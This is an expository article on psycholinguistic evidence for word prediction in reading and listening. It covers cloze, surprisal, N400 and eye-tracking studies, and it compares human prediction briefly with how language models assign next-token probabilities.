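# Do People Predict the Next Word? Evidence from Psycholinguistics and the Comparison with Language Models

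## What it means to predict a word, and how it is measured

Prediction in language comprehension is the use of what a person has already read or heard to prepare for what comes next. Most people asked to finish the fragment "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly…" write "a kite". It is harder to say what happens in the mind of someone who is merely reading it, in the fraction of a second before the next word appears. The word "kite" may already be active in memory, or the reader may have understood only that the boy is about to fly something and be waiting to find out what. *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (DeLong, Urbach and Kutas, 2005) used the fragment to study this question. The fragment has become a stock example in psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language.

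Prediction could help people keep up with conversation by letting them do part of the work before each word arrives. Speech runs at two or three words a second, and people usually begin their reply within about a quarter of a second of the other speaker's last word (Ryskin and Nieuwland, 2023, *Prediction during language comprehension*). Engineers also train language models to predict the next word or piece of a word, which raises the question of whether people do something similar.

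### Four meanings of "prediction"

Much of the disagreement has come from the word "prediction". Kuperberg and Jaeger (2016) reviewed the literature in *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?* and concluded that researchers in different subfields meant quite different things by it and sometimes argued at cross-purposes. Researchers use the word in at least four ways.

In everyday use, a prediction is a conscious guess, as when a reader stops after "fly" and thinks "it will be a kite." Some psychologists of the 1970s and 1980s understood prediction similarly, as a deliberate strategy that demands attention. Few readers notice themselves making such guesses, so prediction in this sense would be rare in ordinary reading.

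Prediction can also mean pre-activation, in which features of a particular word become active in memory before the word arrives. For "kite", these features could include its meaning, its part of speech, its sound or its written form. Pre-activation does not require awareness. Brothers and colleagues (2015), in *Cognition*, define prediction this way, as the expectation of one particular word together with features specific to it, such as its sound or grammatical gender.

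Other researchers think pre-activation is graded and parallel, meaning that readers pre-activate many words at once, to different degrees. Kuperberg and Jaeger give the example of a context that 55% of people continue with word X, 25% with word Y and 20% with word Z. On the graded view, each reader expects all three words, at strengths that match the percentages, and when Z appears, the reader's belief in it rises to nearly 100%. If readers instead pre-activate one word at a time, a reader expects X and moves on to Y and then Z only when X proves wrong. The percentages are compatible with both views because they are averages over people. A figure of 55% could come from a hundred readers who each expect X with a strength of 55%, or from a hundred readers of whom 55 expect only X.

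The weakest meaning, which Kuperberg and Jaeger call the minimal sense, covers every case in which the context changes the state of the comprehension system before the next input arrives, and so makes that input easier to process. They argue for it partly from garden-path sentences, whose first words lead readers to a grammatical analysis that later words show to be wrong. In "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", readers tend to take "warned" as the main verb and then stumble at "conducted". They have no such trouble if the sentence begins "The experienced soldiers who were warned about the dangers". The word "conducted" is the same both times, so the difference must lie in the reader's state just before reaching it. They conclude that almost every theory of sentence comprehension already assumes prediction in this sense.

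The argument is hard to fault, but it establishes very little about the word "kite" itself. A reader who has worked out only that a boy is outdoors and about to fly something satisfies the minimal definition, even if no feature of the word "kite" is active yet. It is therefore useful to keep *prediction* for the minimal sense and *pre-activation* for the stronger claim that features of the word are active before it appears. Pickering and Gambi (2018), in *Predicting while comprehending language*, count only pre-activation as prediction, so they may reject evidence of prediction that Kuperberg and Jaeger would accept.

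Pre-activation also need not involve a whole word. Pickering and Gambi observe that in "The boy went out to the park to fly a kite", people may be unable to predict "fly", but after "to" they can be fairly confident that a verb is coming. They may not predict "park", but they can expect a place large enough for a boy to go to. Meaning, grammar and word form (the sound or spelling of a word) can each be predictable to a different degree. Some researchers speak of prediction only if the reader also commits to the expected word, for instance by adding a kite to the imagined scene before the text mentions one. Such a reader would have to revise the scene if the text said "airplane" instead.

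### Why an easier response does not settle the question

Integration means fitting a word into the meaning the reader has built so far, once the word has arrived. Readers have to do this whether or not they pre-activated anything, so the dispute is over whether pre-activation also happens and how much of the benefit of context comes from it.

Suppose that readers respond more easily to "kite" than to "airplane" at the end of the breezy-day sentence. If pre-activation is the reason, some features of "kite" are already active by the time readers have read "fly a", such as the idea of a thing that people fly, or the sound /k/. The printed word activates the same features, and the response is easier because they are already active. The response to "airplane" is helped less because fewer of its features were active in advance.

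Readers who pre-activate nothing would also respond more easily to "kite." At "fly a," they have in mind a boy, a breeze and an act of flying. The next word's sound and meaning become active only once they see it, and they then join that meaning to the scene. This takes less effort for "kite" than for "airplane" because a kite better suits what they know about boys and breezy days. A response that changes gradually with how expected a word is doesn't show that readers pre-activate words, because a word's fit with a scene can vary by degrees just as pre-activation can.

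The same ambiguity arises for sound. Kuperberg and Jaeger describe a reader who is nearly certain that a sentence is about a boy flying a kite. That certainty could activate the sounds of "kite" before the word appears. Alternatively, the printed word could first activate its own sounds and those of similar words, and the reader's idea of the event could then help pick the right ones. Context speeds up sound processing in both cases, but only the first is pre-activation.

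Pickering and Gambi regard activity that precedes the word as by far the clearest evidence of prediction. One would expect faster or easier processing of the word itself whether or not it was pre-activated.

### How expected a word is

The cloze task, which dates from 1953, is the oldest way to measure how expected a word is. Participants read a fragment and write down how it continues, and a word's cloze probability is the share of them who supply it. For the breezy-day fragment, DeLong and colleagues report a cloze probability of 86% for "a" and, when participants saw the sentence up to the article, 89% for "kite". A context is constraining if most people expect the same word after it. Constraint depends only on the most popular completion, not on the word the experimenter then shows, so "airplane" can be improbable in a highly constraining context. *Sentence-final completion norms for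 2925 Mexican Spanish sentence contexts* gives "Wally wanted to buy a beer, but he was too…" as an example of a less constraining context, where "young", "broke", "drunk" and "poor" are all reasonable.

Participants in a cloze task answer deliberately and without time pressure, which may be quite unlike what a reader does in a few hundred milliseconds. Pickering and Gambi note that instructions also vary, with some experimenters asking for the most natural completion and others for the first that comes to mind. Cloze also distinguishes poorly between unlikely words. With 30 participants, the smallest score above zero is one in 30, or about 3%, so "airplane" and "accordion" might both score zero after "fly", even though only "airplane" makes sense.

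Surprisal turns a probability into a quantity that grows as a word becomes less expected. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability given its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the probability of "kite" after "fly a" is 0.89, its surprisal is −log₂ 0.89, or about 0.17 bits. A word with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits. A word with a probability of zero would have infinite surprisal, which is one reason researchers seldom rely on cloze scores alone. Researchers often use surprisal to estimate how hard a word is to process, and they test that idea against reading times. But surprisal is calculated from probability alone, so it does not show why a word is hard. A high-surprisal word could be hard because the reader had not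 pre-activated it or because it is hard to integrate.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a context's possible continuations, each weighted by its probability, so it can be calculated before the next word arrives. For the context with continuations at 55%, 25% and 20%, entropy is about 1.44 bits. If one continuation were certain, it would be zero. Pickering and Gambi point out that if entropy affected how people read the context, this would be strong evidence of prediction, because the effect would occur before the word in question.

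Researchers now often calculate surprisal and entropy using probabilities from a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to the next token given the preceding text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The simplest models estimate these probabilities by counting how often each word follows the previous few in a large collection of text. Current models are neural networks, which turn the preceding tokens into lists of numbers, pass these through many layers of arithmetic, and produce a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The arithmetic depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network on next-token prediction, in which a program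 calculates the surprisal of the actual next token at each position in existing text and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. They usually then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions. To find the surprisal of "kite", a researcher gives the model the fragment up to "a" and calculates the surprisal from the probability it assigns to "kite". If the word consists of several tokens, the researcher adds up their surprisals.

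### How people respond

Researchers can print out a language model's probabilities for the next token before it arrives, but psycholinguists have to infer a reader's predictions from brain activity and eye movements.

The N400 is a negative deflection in the brain's electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is smaller when the word is expected. Researchers record it with electrodes on the scalp while participants read or listen, then average the voltage over many words to cancel out unrelated activity. Any potentially meaningful word produces an N400. How common the word is, whether the participant has just seen it and how concrete its meaning is also affect the N400's size, so results depend heavily on which words researchers compare.

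In eye-tracking studies of reading, a camera records how long readers look at each word, which words they skip and when they go back. Readers need no second task, such as pressing a button, that might change the way they read. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, take skips and first fixations to reflect early processing, such as recognising the word, and returns to earlier text to reflect later processing, possibly including integration. Skipping a word doesn't prove that the reader predicted it, because readers pick up some information about the next word from the edge of their vision before they decide where to look.

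Both methods mostly capture a response to a word that has already arrived. A visual-world experiment can detect an earlier response by tracking where people look in a picture while they listen to a sentence about it. If the picture shows a kite, a ball and a dog, and listeners look at the kite while the speaker is still saying "fly", the sound of "kite" cannot have caused the look. However, the picture reduces an open-ended choice to a few objects, so, as Wong and colleagues observe, it is unclear how much of the anticipation comes from the language and how much from the display. A look at the kite also does not show whether the listener has pre-activated the word "kite" or only the idea of something to fly. Readers have no picture to narrow their choices, and to detect a prediction before the noun appears, experimenters need an earlier word whose form depends on that noun. This is why DeLong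 and colleagues measured the response to "a" and "an".

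## Why psycholinguists doubted prediction

In the early 1960s, experimenters found that people recognise a word more easily in noise, or after a very brief glimpse, if a sentence has led up to it. They assumed that people form hypotheses about the next word and check them against what they hear or see. By the 1980s most researchers had dropped this assumption, as Van Petten and Luka recount in *Prediction during language comprehension* (2012). Their objections concerned the number of words that could come next, the way people recognise words, the low odds of a correct guess and the ambiguity of the evidence. Most of these objections were to the idea that people pick out a word in advance, and they are much weaker if readers only pre-activate some of its features.

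### Too many possible words

The linguist Ray Jackendoff objected in 2002 that after "The big star's beside a little…", a listener might well expect a noun, but that this "still leaves open some tens of thousands of choices". The psychologist Kenneth Forster had made a fuller argument in 1981. He imagined an experiment in which the context "The bird flew down onto the…" helped readers recognise "branch", "perch", "ledge", "lawn" and "verandah", but not "mirror", "moon" or "pencil". He saw nothing that the helped words had in common except that each was a plausible ending. To predict these words, readers would therefore have to work out every plausible ending separately, finish before the next word appeared, and do so with less effort than reading the word would take.

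Psycholinguists who doubted prediction argued that a sentence can continue in a great many ways. A reader who guessed one continuation would usually be wrong, and listing all the likely ones would take too long, so readers would do better to wait for the next word.

The number of possible words, however, matters less than how evenly they share the probability. If 32,768 nouns were equally likely to follow "a little", the entropy of the next word would be 15 bits (2¹⁵ = 32,768). Thousands of nouns could also follow "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a…", but 89% of people choose "kite". Even if the remaining 11% were spread evenly over 32,768 other nouns, the entropy would be only about 2.2 bits, roughly the same as for a choice among four or five equally likely words. This reply works only for contexts that strongly constrain the next word, which "The big star's beside a little…"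 does not.

In both kinds of context, readers could predict features of the next word instead of betting on one word or listing candidates. "The bird flew down onto the…" could activate a few features, such as being outdoors and being something a bird can land on. Any word with those features would then be easier to recognise, including words the reader had not thought of. Forster's five helped words fit that description quite well, so readers would not need to think of "verandah" separately. Jackendoff's example also contains a prediction, because a listener who expects a noun has already prepared for some words and not others.

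Van Petten and Luka add that people can complete sentences in a cloze task with hardly any instruction, so coming up with a likely word is not hard. The dispute is about whether people do so spontaneously and fast enough to keep up with reading or speech. Van Petten and Luka also argue that the objection rests on an unstated assumption that prediction uses up effort that could be better used elsewhere, or that a wrong prediction is worse than none.

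### Words activated by sound alone

Many researchers of the period, including Forster, assumed what Pickering and Gambi call "bottom-up priority", meaning that the sound or print of a word must activate it in memory before context can affect it.

William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler developed the best-known version for speech, the cohort theory. *Some studies of lexical access at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics* (Levelt, 1990) illustrates it with the word "captain". The first 100 to 150 milliseconds of the word activate a cohort of all the words the listener knows that begin the same way, including "capsule" and "capital". Once the listener has heard "capt", "capsule" and "capital" drop out but "captor" and "captive" remain. The listener identifies "captain" during its last vowel, when no other candidate is left.

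Marslen-Wilson and Tyler (1980), in *The temporal structure of spoken language understanding*, concluded from word-by-word experiments that listeners combine the sounds they hear with grammar, meaning and the wider discourse. In this early theory, though, context could only help listeners choose among candidate words that the sound had supplied. In a later version, Marslen-Wilson (1987) held that context does not affect even that choice, and acts only when listeners combine the candidates' meanings and grammar with the rest of the sentence. If either version is right, a sentence about flying cannot activate "kite" before the listener hears its first sound.

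Pienie Zwitserlood's 1989 experiments became a standard reference for this view. She used cross-modal priming, in which listeners heard a passage that broke off partway through a word, saw a printed word on a screen, and decided as quickly as they could whether it was a real word. If the first part of "captain" has activated that word's meaning, listeners should respond faster to a related word such as "ship". Faster responses to "money" would show that "capital" was active too. One of her texts describes sailors mourning their captain at his graveside. Levelt reports that listeners could identify a plausible word such as "captain" earlier in such a text, but that implausible words with the same beginning still became active, just as they did without context.

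This result counts against the idea that context admits only the expected word, but it is much weaker evidence against graded pre-activation. Listeners given the graveside context could have begun to activate "captain" before hearing it, and the sound "cap" would still have activated the other candidates. Such a head start would explain why they recognized "captain" earlier, but so would context that only helped them choose among candidates.

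Nooteboom, Janse and colleagues (2000) cast doubt on Zwitserlood's experiment in *Multiple activation and early context effects*. They ran a similar experiment and found no consistent priming from partial words. Zwitserlood had given each listener only some of the conditions and then normalised the data, whereas they gave every listener all of them. When they simulated both designs, Zwitserlood's method easily produced statistically significant effects that were not real. They then asked listeners to respond to words that rhymed with a cue, and found effects of context before the sound could have singled out the word. The rhyme cue may itself have activated the word, so this second experiment shows only that context can act early under some conditions.

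*Continuous integration of phonetic and semantic constraints on spoken-word recognition*, an eye-tracking study, helps explain how listeners can use context and still consider an implausible word. Listeners heard a verb that made one pictured object more plausible than another, and they initially favoured the plausible one. The experimenters had altered the plausible object's spoken name so that its vowel carried traces of the other object's name. As listeners heard the vowel, they looked more at the implausible object. Sound can therefore activate an implausible word after context has already favoured another, so this activation doesn't show that context takes effect only later.

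Walter Kintsch, who studied how people understand whole texts, gave context an even later role. In his 1988 model, each word first activates its meanings and associations, whether or not they suit the text. A later step strengthens those that fit together and weakens the rest. Kintsch presented the model as an alternative to theories in which readers form expectations. Research on ambiguous words seemed to support this separation between activating meanings and selecting among them. *Lexical and sentential priming in competition* (Hernandez et al., 2001) describes experiments in which people appeared to access all the meanings of an ambiguous word at once, whichever meaning the context favoured.

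Evidence on timing made a long delay hard to defend. Pickering and Gambi cite a 1973 study in which Marslen-Wilson asked people to repeat speech as they heard it. Some lagged little more than 250 milliseconds behind the speaker, and even their mistakes depended on the preceding context.

In 1999, Van Petten and colleagues measured the timing more precisely by recording the N400 to spoken words. They first played listeners longer and longer pieces of each word, adding 50 milliseconds at a time, to find how much people needed to hear to identify it. They then put the words into sentences. When a word did not fit and began with different sounds from the expected one, the brain's response to it diverged from the response to the expected word about 200 milliseconds before people had heard enough to identify it. When the word began with the same sounds, such as "captive" in place of "captain",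 the responses diverged only when a listener could tell that the word was not "captain".

Listeners who had pre-activated the sounds of "captain" would respond this way because they would notice the first wrong sound. Listeners who had pre-activated nothing would also respond this way if the first sounds activated several candidate words and none fit the sentence. The experiment is strong evidence against Kintsch's view that context is used late, but it leaves open whether context can activate a word before any of its sound arrives.

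### Most guesses would be wrong

Even if context can activate words in advance, it might usually activate the wrong ones. Philip Gough and colleagues wrote in 1981 that if a reader's predictions "are precise enough to help, they are wrong too often to do so". Earlier cloze studies, in which people guess a missing word, had found that the average probability of a correct guess was only 0.2 to 0.3. Gough argued that a prediction must specify a word to be useful, that most such predictions will be wrong, and that the harm from the wrong ones outweighs the benefit of the occasional right one.

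Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, collected data that can test this on ordinary prose. They used 55 short passages, totaling 2,689 words, from news articles, popular science magazines and fiction. In an online survey, 470 people saw the beginning of a passage, typed the word they thought would come next, then saw one more word of the passage and guessed again. About 40 people guessed each word. Another 84 people read the same passages while a camera tracked their eyes. Luke and Christianson (2017) later released the data as the Provo Corpus.

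They count a word as highly predictable if its cloze probability is above 0.67. Their results for content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and function words (such as "the" and "of") are as follows.

| | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cloze probability | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Highly predictable words | 8% | 5% | 2% | 4% | 19% |
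| Words that were the most popular guess | 26% | 28% | 9% | 19% | 40% |
| Guesses of the right word class | 72% | 72% | 30% | 25% | 42% |

Gough was right that words are hard to guess. Only 5% of content words were highly predictable, and the most popular guess was wrong for about seven words in ten, so a reader who committed to one word each time would usually be wrong.

The last row of the table suggests that a prediction can be useful without specifying the exact word. When the next word was a noun or a verb, people chose a word of the right class 72% of the time. Their wrong guesses also tended to be close in meaning to the actual word. Luke and Christianson measured this with latent semantic analysis, which estimates how similar two words are from the texts in which they occur. The average similarity between nouns and the guesses people made for them was 0.34, about the same as between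 "process" and "procedure". It was 0.17 when the researchers paired nouns and guesses at random. Readers also spent less time on words whose class and meaning were easier to anticipate, even after the researchers accounted for cloze probability.

Surprisal also helps explain why preparation can be useful even when a word's cloze score is low. A word with a probability of 0.13, the average for content words, has a surprisal of about 2.9 bits, compared with 15 bits for one of 32,768 equally likely words. The context has ruled out most of the alternatives, even though the most popular guess may well be wrong.

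Gough's argument also depends on wrong guesses slowing readers down. In experiments on attention, a cue that points to the wrong place slows people down, and many psychologists expected a wrong prediction about a word to do the same. In the 1970s and 1980s they tested this by measuring how quickly people could read aloud the last word of a sentence, or decide that it was a real word. Compared with neutral sentences such as "The next word is…", people usually responded faster to expected words but no slower to unexpected ones.

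Researchers largely concluded that readers do not predict, because they expected wrong predictions to make reading harder and did not find this added difficulty. The result counts against one kind of prediction, in which a reader commits to a single word and has to recover if it is wrong. It fits graded pre-activation, in which readers partly activate several likely words in advance, as well as it fits no prediction at all. It also removes one reason to think prediction would be a bad strategy, since readers can make many wrong predictions and still benefit overall if the mistakes do not make reading harder.

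Luke and Christianson tested whether wrong predictions slow normal reading by examining words that were not the most popular guess. After "Her primary achievement", 87% of people guessed "was", but the text continued with "lay". After a passage about Easter Island and "its somewhat", the most popular guess was "barren", at 10%, but the next word was "isolated". Only one person guessed "lay", and only one guessed "isolated". If a strong but wrong expectation slowed readers down, they should have had more trouble with words like "lay" than with words like "isolated". In general they did not. When there was a strong competitor, such as "was" in the first example, readers skipped unexpected content words more often and were less likely to fixate them a second time before moving on. They also read unexpected function words faster. The only sign of difficulty was that they went back to earlier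 text slightly more often.

Luke and Christianson explain the benefit by treating guessing as a race in which the most active word wins. For people to guess "lay" even once when "was" is so active, "lay" must itself be quite active. "Isolated" needed less activation because its competitors were weak. A controlled experiment by Frisson, Harvey and Staub (2017) supports their explanation. People read an unexpected but plausible word no more slowly when another word was highly predictable than when none was. They read the unexpected word more easily if it was related in meaning to the predictable one.

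Failed predictions may still make reading harder in ways that eye movements do not reveal. Van Petten and Luka found that unexpected words quite often elicit a positive brain wave after the N400, and that one form of this wave follows words that are unexpected but make sense. They suggest that this form could reflect the effect of a failed prediction. Such a wave does not by itself show that the reader lost any time.

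Written passages may also make language look less predictable than it is in everyday use. Pickering and Gambi note that people in conversation repeat one another and follow familiar sequences, such as a question and its answer. But experimenters have mostly used unusually predictable sentences, a criticism that Huettig and Mani made in later work. Given Luke and Christianson's figures, people probably don't regularly predict exact words when reading ordinary prose, though they could still predict much about grammar and meaning.

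### Evidence that fitted both accounts

Brain recordings from the early 1980s did not settle whether context has its effect before or after a word arrives, because researchers could explain them either way. In *Reading Senseless Sentences*, Kutas and Hillyard (1980) discovered the N400, a negative brain wave, by showing people 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. A random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that made little sense. Eleven people read moderately odd endings, such as "He took a sip from the waterfall", and twelve others read very odd ones, such as "He took a sip from the transmitter". Both kinds of ending elicited the N400, which was larger for the very odd ones.

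Surprise alone could not explain the N400, which is a negative wave. Unexpected events usually elicit a positive wave, and so did sensible endings in oversized letters when nine other people read them. Kutas and Hillyard opened their paper with the idea that readers continually test hypotheses about upcoming words, but they tentatively interpreted the N400 as a sign of "reprocessing", a second attempt to interpret a word that did not make sense. On that interpretation, the important processing happens after the reader sees the word.

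They also could not tell from their sentences whether the N400 reflected an unexpected word or a senseless one, since "transmitter" was both. In 1984 they therefore used sensible endings that differed in cloze probability. The N400 shrank as cloze probability rose, with a correlation of about −0.9. Van Petten and Luka write that a word that 90% of people supply elicits a smaller N400 than one that 70% supply, which elicits a smaller N400 than one that 30% supply.

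This pattern is equally compatible with integration and pre-activation. People completing a fragment in a cloze task tend to choose a word that fits it well, so cloze probability is also a rough measure of fit. The 90% word could elicit a smaller N400 than the 30% word because more of it was already active, or because it was easier to integrate once it arrived. Both explanations would remain possible even if cloze probability and N400 size were perfectly correlated.

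Kutas and Hillyard also compared different senseless endings. After "The pizza was too hot to…", the word "drink" elicited a larger N400 than "eat" but a smaller one than "cry". Readers may have pre-activated the meaning of "eat", and with it some features of "drink", which also involves taking something into the mouth. Or they may have only checked each word against the sentence and found that "drink" matched it better than "cry". Van Petten and Luka favour the second explanation and take the finding as evidence against the prediction of specific words. It is better evidence that context can help readers process a word they did not specifically expect, which is consistent with graded pre-activation.

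Researchers now mostly regard the N400 as a normal response to a word, reduced by helpful context, rather than as a reaction to nonsense. Early words in an isolated sentence elicit a large N400 even when they make sense, and the response shrinks as the context builds up. This view fits the reaction-time experiments, which also found a benefit for expected words and no cost for others. But a smaller N400 does not show when the benefit begins. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, describe a smaller N400 to an expected noun as necessary but not sufficient evidence of pre-activation.

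### Prediction as a by-product

Jackendoff later helped develop a theory of prediction. Huettig, Audring and Jackendoff (2022), in *A parallel architecture perspective on pre-activation and prediction in language processing*, treat prediction as pre-activation and describe it as a "natural byproduct" of processing language. They begin with what people store in memory, which they take to include words, idioms such as "kick the bucket" and patterns of grammar, all in the same basic format.

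A stored item becomes active as soon as the input matches its beginning, which they call the incipit. The rest of the item, or remainder, becomes active with it, before the listener has heard it. Someone who hears "kick the" could pre-activate "bucket" this way. Activation can also spread to items with related meanings. Many items become active together and compete, so the listener doesn't commit to one continuation or compile Forster's list.

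According to the cohort theory, hearing "cap" activates "captain" and "capsule". This also activates the sounds that would complete them, so listeners are predicting within a word even if, as the theory's supporters believed, only sound can make a word a candidate.

Huettig and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and reinterpret earlier experiments, so their paper explains how pre-activation could take little effort but does not show how often readers pre-activate an exact word. It does answer Jackendoff's 2002 objection. The words "a little" match the beginning of a stored pattern for a noun phrase, in which an article and an optional adjective come before a noun. A listener who hears "The big star's beside a little…" can therefore pre-activate the noun part of the pattern even though tens of thousands of nouns are still possible.

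## Two experiments of 1999: anticipating the kind of thing that comes next

Someone who expects a noun after "a little" has used only grammar to narrow the options. Two experiments published in 1999 tested whether people also prepare for the noun's meaning. In one, researchers tracked listeners' eyes as they looked at a picture. In the other, they recorded readers' brain responses to nouns that hardly anyone would have guessed. The listeners responded before they heard the noun, but the picture showed them the possible answers. The readers had no picture, but the researchers measured their responses only after the noun appeared.

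### The boy and the cake

By the late 1990s, researchers knew that people look at things almost as soon as they hear them described. When someone said "Touch the plain red square" and only one object in view was plain, people often began to look at it before they heard "square". Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide, psychologists at the University of York, asked whether a verb could have the same effect. Unlike an adjective such as "plain", a verb comes before the description of the object, so a listener who looks at a cake on hearing "eat" is looking at something the speaker has not yet begun to describe.

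In *Incremental interpretation at verbs* (1999), Altmann and Kamide report two experiments, each with 24 students who were native English speakers. The researchers made 16 scenes from clip art. One showed a boy sitting on the floor with a toy train set, a toy car, a balloon and a birthday cake. With this scene, some students heard "The boy will eat the cake" and others heard "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only thing the boy could eat, but he could move any of the objects. Another 16 scenes came with sentences that mentioned something missing from the picture.

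The picture appeared as the sentence began. In the first experiment, students pressed a button to say whether the sentence could apply to the picture, while a head-mounted camera recorded the position of one eye 250 times a second. Altmann and Kamide measured when each student first moved their eyes to the cake after the verb began, ignoring movements that began earlier because the verb could not have caused them. The table gives the results for all 16 scenes, with "cake" standing for whatever the sentence went on to name.

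| | After "eat" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: trials on which the first look began before the word "cake" | 54% | 38% |
| Experiment 1: average start of the first look | 85 ms before "cake" began | 127 ms after "cake" began |
| Experiment 2: trials on which the first look began before the word "cake" | 32% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: average start of the first look | 291 ms after "cake" began | 536 ms after "cake" began |

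Students in the first experiment began moving their eyes toward the cake an average of 228 milliseconds after the end of "eat". Preparing an eye movement can take up to 200 milliseconds, so some of them must have begun preparing almost as soon as the verb ended. The picture and the noun were the same in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions must have come from the verb.

"Move" was not a perfectly neutral comparison, because students looked at the cake more than at the other objects even after hearing that verb. A birthday cake may be eye-catching, and it may also be the most likely thing for the boy to move. When 50 other people saw the scenes and completed fragments such as "the boy will move the…", they named the cake, or the equivalent object in other scenes, twice as often as any one of the other objects. If listeners also anticipated the cake to some extent after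 "move", the gap between the two verbs understates how much they anticipate.

Having to judge each sentence might have encouraged students to think ahead, so in the second experiment the researchers removed the task and told students that they need not pay particular attention to the sentences. The verb still made a difference, but the looks came about 350 milliseconds later. Even after "eat", the average first look now began after the start of "cake". The evidence for prediction in this experiment is that 32% of first looks began before "cake" when the verb was "eat", compared with 18% when it was "move". The study is often summarised as showing that listeners look at the cake before they hear the word, which describes the average result in the first experiment but only a minority of trials in the second.

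The result was the same in both halves of the session, so students probably did not develop a strategy as they went along. However, half of the sentences still mentioned something not in the picture, and Altmann and Kamide accept that some students may have been silently checking each sentence against the scene.

Altmann and Kamide proposed that a listener who hears "eat" activates knowledge about the things people eat and compares it with the objects in view. They describe this knowledge as an abstraction over many possible words, and write that "no single lexical concept" can be active at that point. On their account, listeners anticipated something edible and found it in the scene.

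### What the picture contributes

In a 2015 review, Falk Huettig, one of the researchers behind the by-product theory of prediction, objected that listeners in such experiments can see the cake before they hear "eat". Seeing it may already have activated the idea of a cake, and perhaps its name, in which case the verb would only re-activate it. In most conversations, people talk about things that are not in front of them, so a listener who hears "eat" has to think of possible foods without a picture.

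Listeners saw the same picture whichever verb they heard, so they still used the verb before the noun arrived, and their looks are evidence of prediction in the minimal sense. But the picture makes prediction much easier. If the boy could move any of four objects and all were equally likely, the entropy of the next noun would be 2 bits. After "eat" it would be zero, because only one object is edible. Without a picture, hundreds of foods could follow "eat", and the experiment does not show whether listeners would activate any of them.

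Huettig and Ernesto Guerra reported in 2019 that how long listeners have with the picture matters a great deal. They used the Dutch articles "de" and "het", which both mean "the" but go with nouns of different grammatical gender. Kukona (2025), in *Speech rate and associations in predictive sentence processing*, gives one of their sentences, which began "Kijk naar de afgebeelde…" ("Look at the pictured…"). Only one object in the display had a name that takes "de", so listeners could in principle identify it as soon as they heard the article.

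When listeners had four seconds to look at the display beforehand, they looked at the right object early at both slow and normal speech rates, but when they had only one second, they did so only if the speech was slow. In a third experiment, Huettig and Guerra again gave listeners one second but told them to predict, which produced only a small effect at the normal rate. The long preview may have given people time to name each object silently and recall the gender of its name. When they heard the article, they would then have had only to choose among names that were already active.

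These limits may be less severe for verbs. The article "de" does not indicate what an object looks like or is used for, so it helps only a listener who has already thought of the object's name. But anyone who recognises a cake knows that it is edible. Altmann and Kamide gave their students no preview, and the students still reacted to "eat". They did have some extra time, since the speaker paused for about a fifth of a second after the verb. Including the pause, about 700 milliseconds passed between the start of "eat" and the start of "cake".

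Anuenue Kukona, a psychologist at the University of Greenwich, tested verbs at much higher speeds by tracking computer mouse movements. In each of two online experiments, 52 people saw two pictures at the top of the screen for half a second, then heard a sentence such as "What the pilot will fly, which is shown here, is the helicopter" and had to click on the object it named. One picture always showed that object. The other showed either something related only to the verb, such as a kite, or something unrelated, such as a book.

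Kukona measured the cursor's average horizontal position while people heard "which is shown here, is the", before they heard "helicopter". Zero was the middle of the screen, and the helicopter was centred at 0.85.

| Sentence and speech rate | Cursor position with a kite | Cursor position with a book |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "What everyone will discuss…", normal rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Experiment 1: "What the pilot will fly…", normal rate | 0.42 | 0.50 |
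| Experiment 2: "What the pilot will fly…", normal rate | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Experiment 2: "What the pilot will fly…", double speed | 0.21 | 0.25 |

People moved the mouse towards the picture of the helicopter before they heard its name, even when the speech ran at nearly nine syllables a second. They moved it less far when the other picture was a kite, although a pilot is unlikely to fly one. At double speed, both the movement towards the helicopter and the kite's effect shrank to a little under half their size at the normal rate. Some of that reduction may be unrelated to prediction, because people also had half as long to move the mouse.

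These results seem to conflict with those of Huettig and Guerra, who found no early looks at a normal speaking rate after a preview twice as long, but Kukona's task was easier in several ways. It showed only two objects, and the meanings of "pilot" and "fly" both pointed to the helicopter. The words "which is shown here" gave people extra time to work out the answer, and having to click on an object gave them a reason to move early. Together, the two studies suggest that listeners can quickly use meaning to choose between a few visible objects, but take longer to do so using a grammatical cue.

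### Associations between words

The effect of the kite raises a second problem, which is how people arrive at their predictions. Kukona describes earlier visual-world experiments in which listeners looked at objects that the sentence had ruled out. After "Toby will arrest the…", they looked at a policeman more than at unrelated objects, although Toby was much more likely to arrest a crook. After "The boy will eat the white…", they looked at a white car. In another experiment, when a woman's voice said "I would like to wear the nice…", listeners looked at a tie more than at unrelated objects, although a dress was a more likely ending.

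Activation can spread from a word to others that people associate with it, regardless of the rest of the sentence. "Arrest" brings policemen to mind as well as criminals. Pickering and Gambi call this prediction-by-association, and others have called it "dumb" prediction. It could also explain the original result. Listeners may have looked at the cake because they associate cakes with eating, without working out that the boy was about to eat something in the room.

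Prediction by association still meets the minimal definition, but it is much weaker evidence that the listener has understood where the sentence is going. Kukona's results show that association with the verb alone cannot explain people's choices. People clearly preferred the helicopter to the kite, although the verbs in Kukona's sentences were almost equally related to the two kinds of object. On latent semantic analysis, the measure of similarity in meaning that Luke and Christianson used, the averages were 0.28 for the helicopter and its equivalents and 0.27 for the kite and its equivalents.

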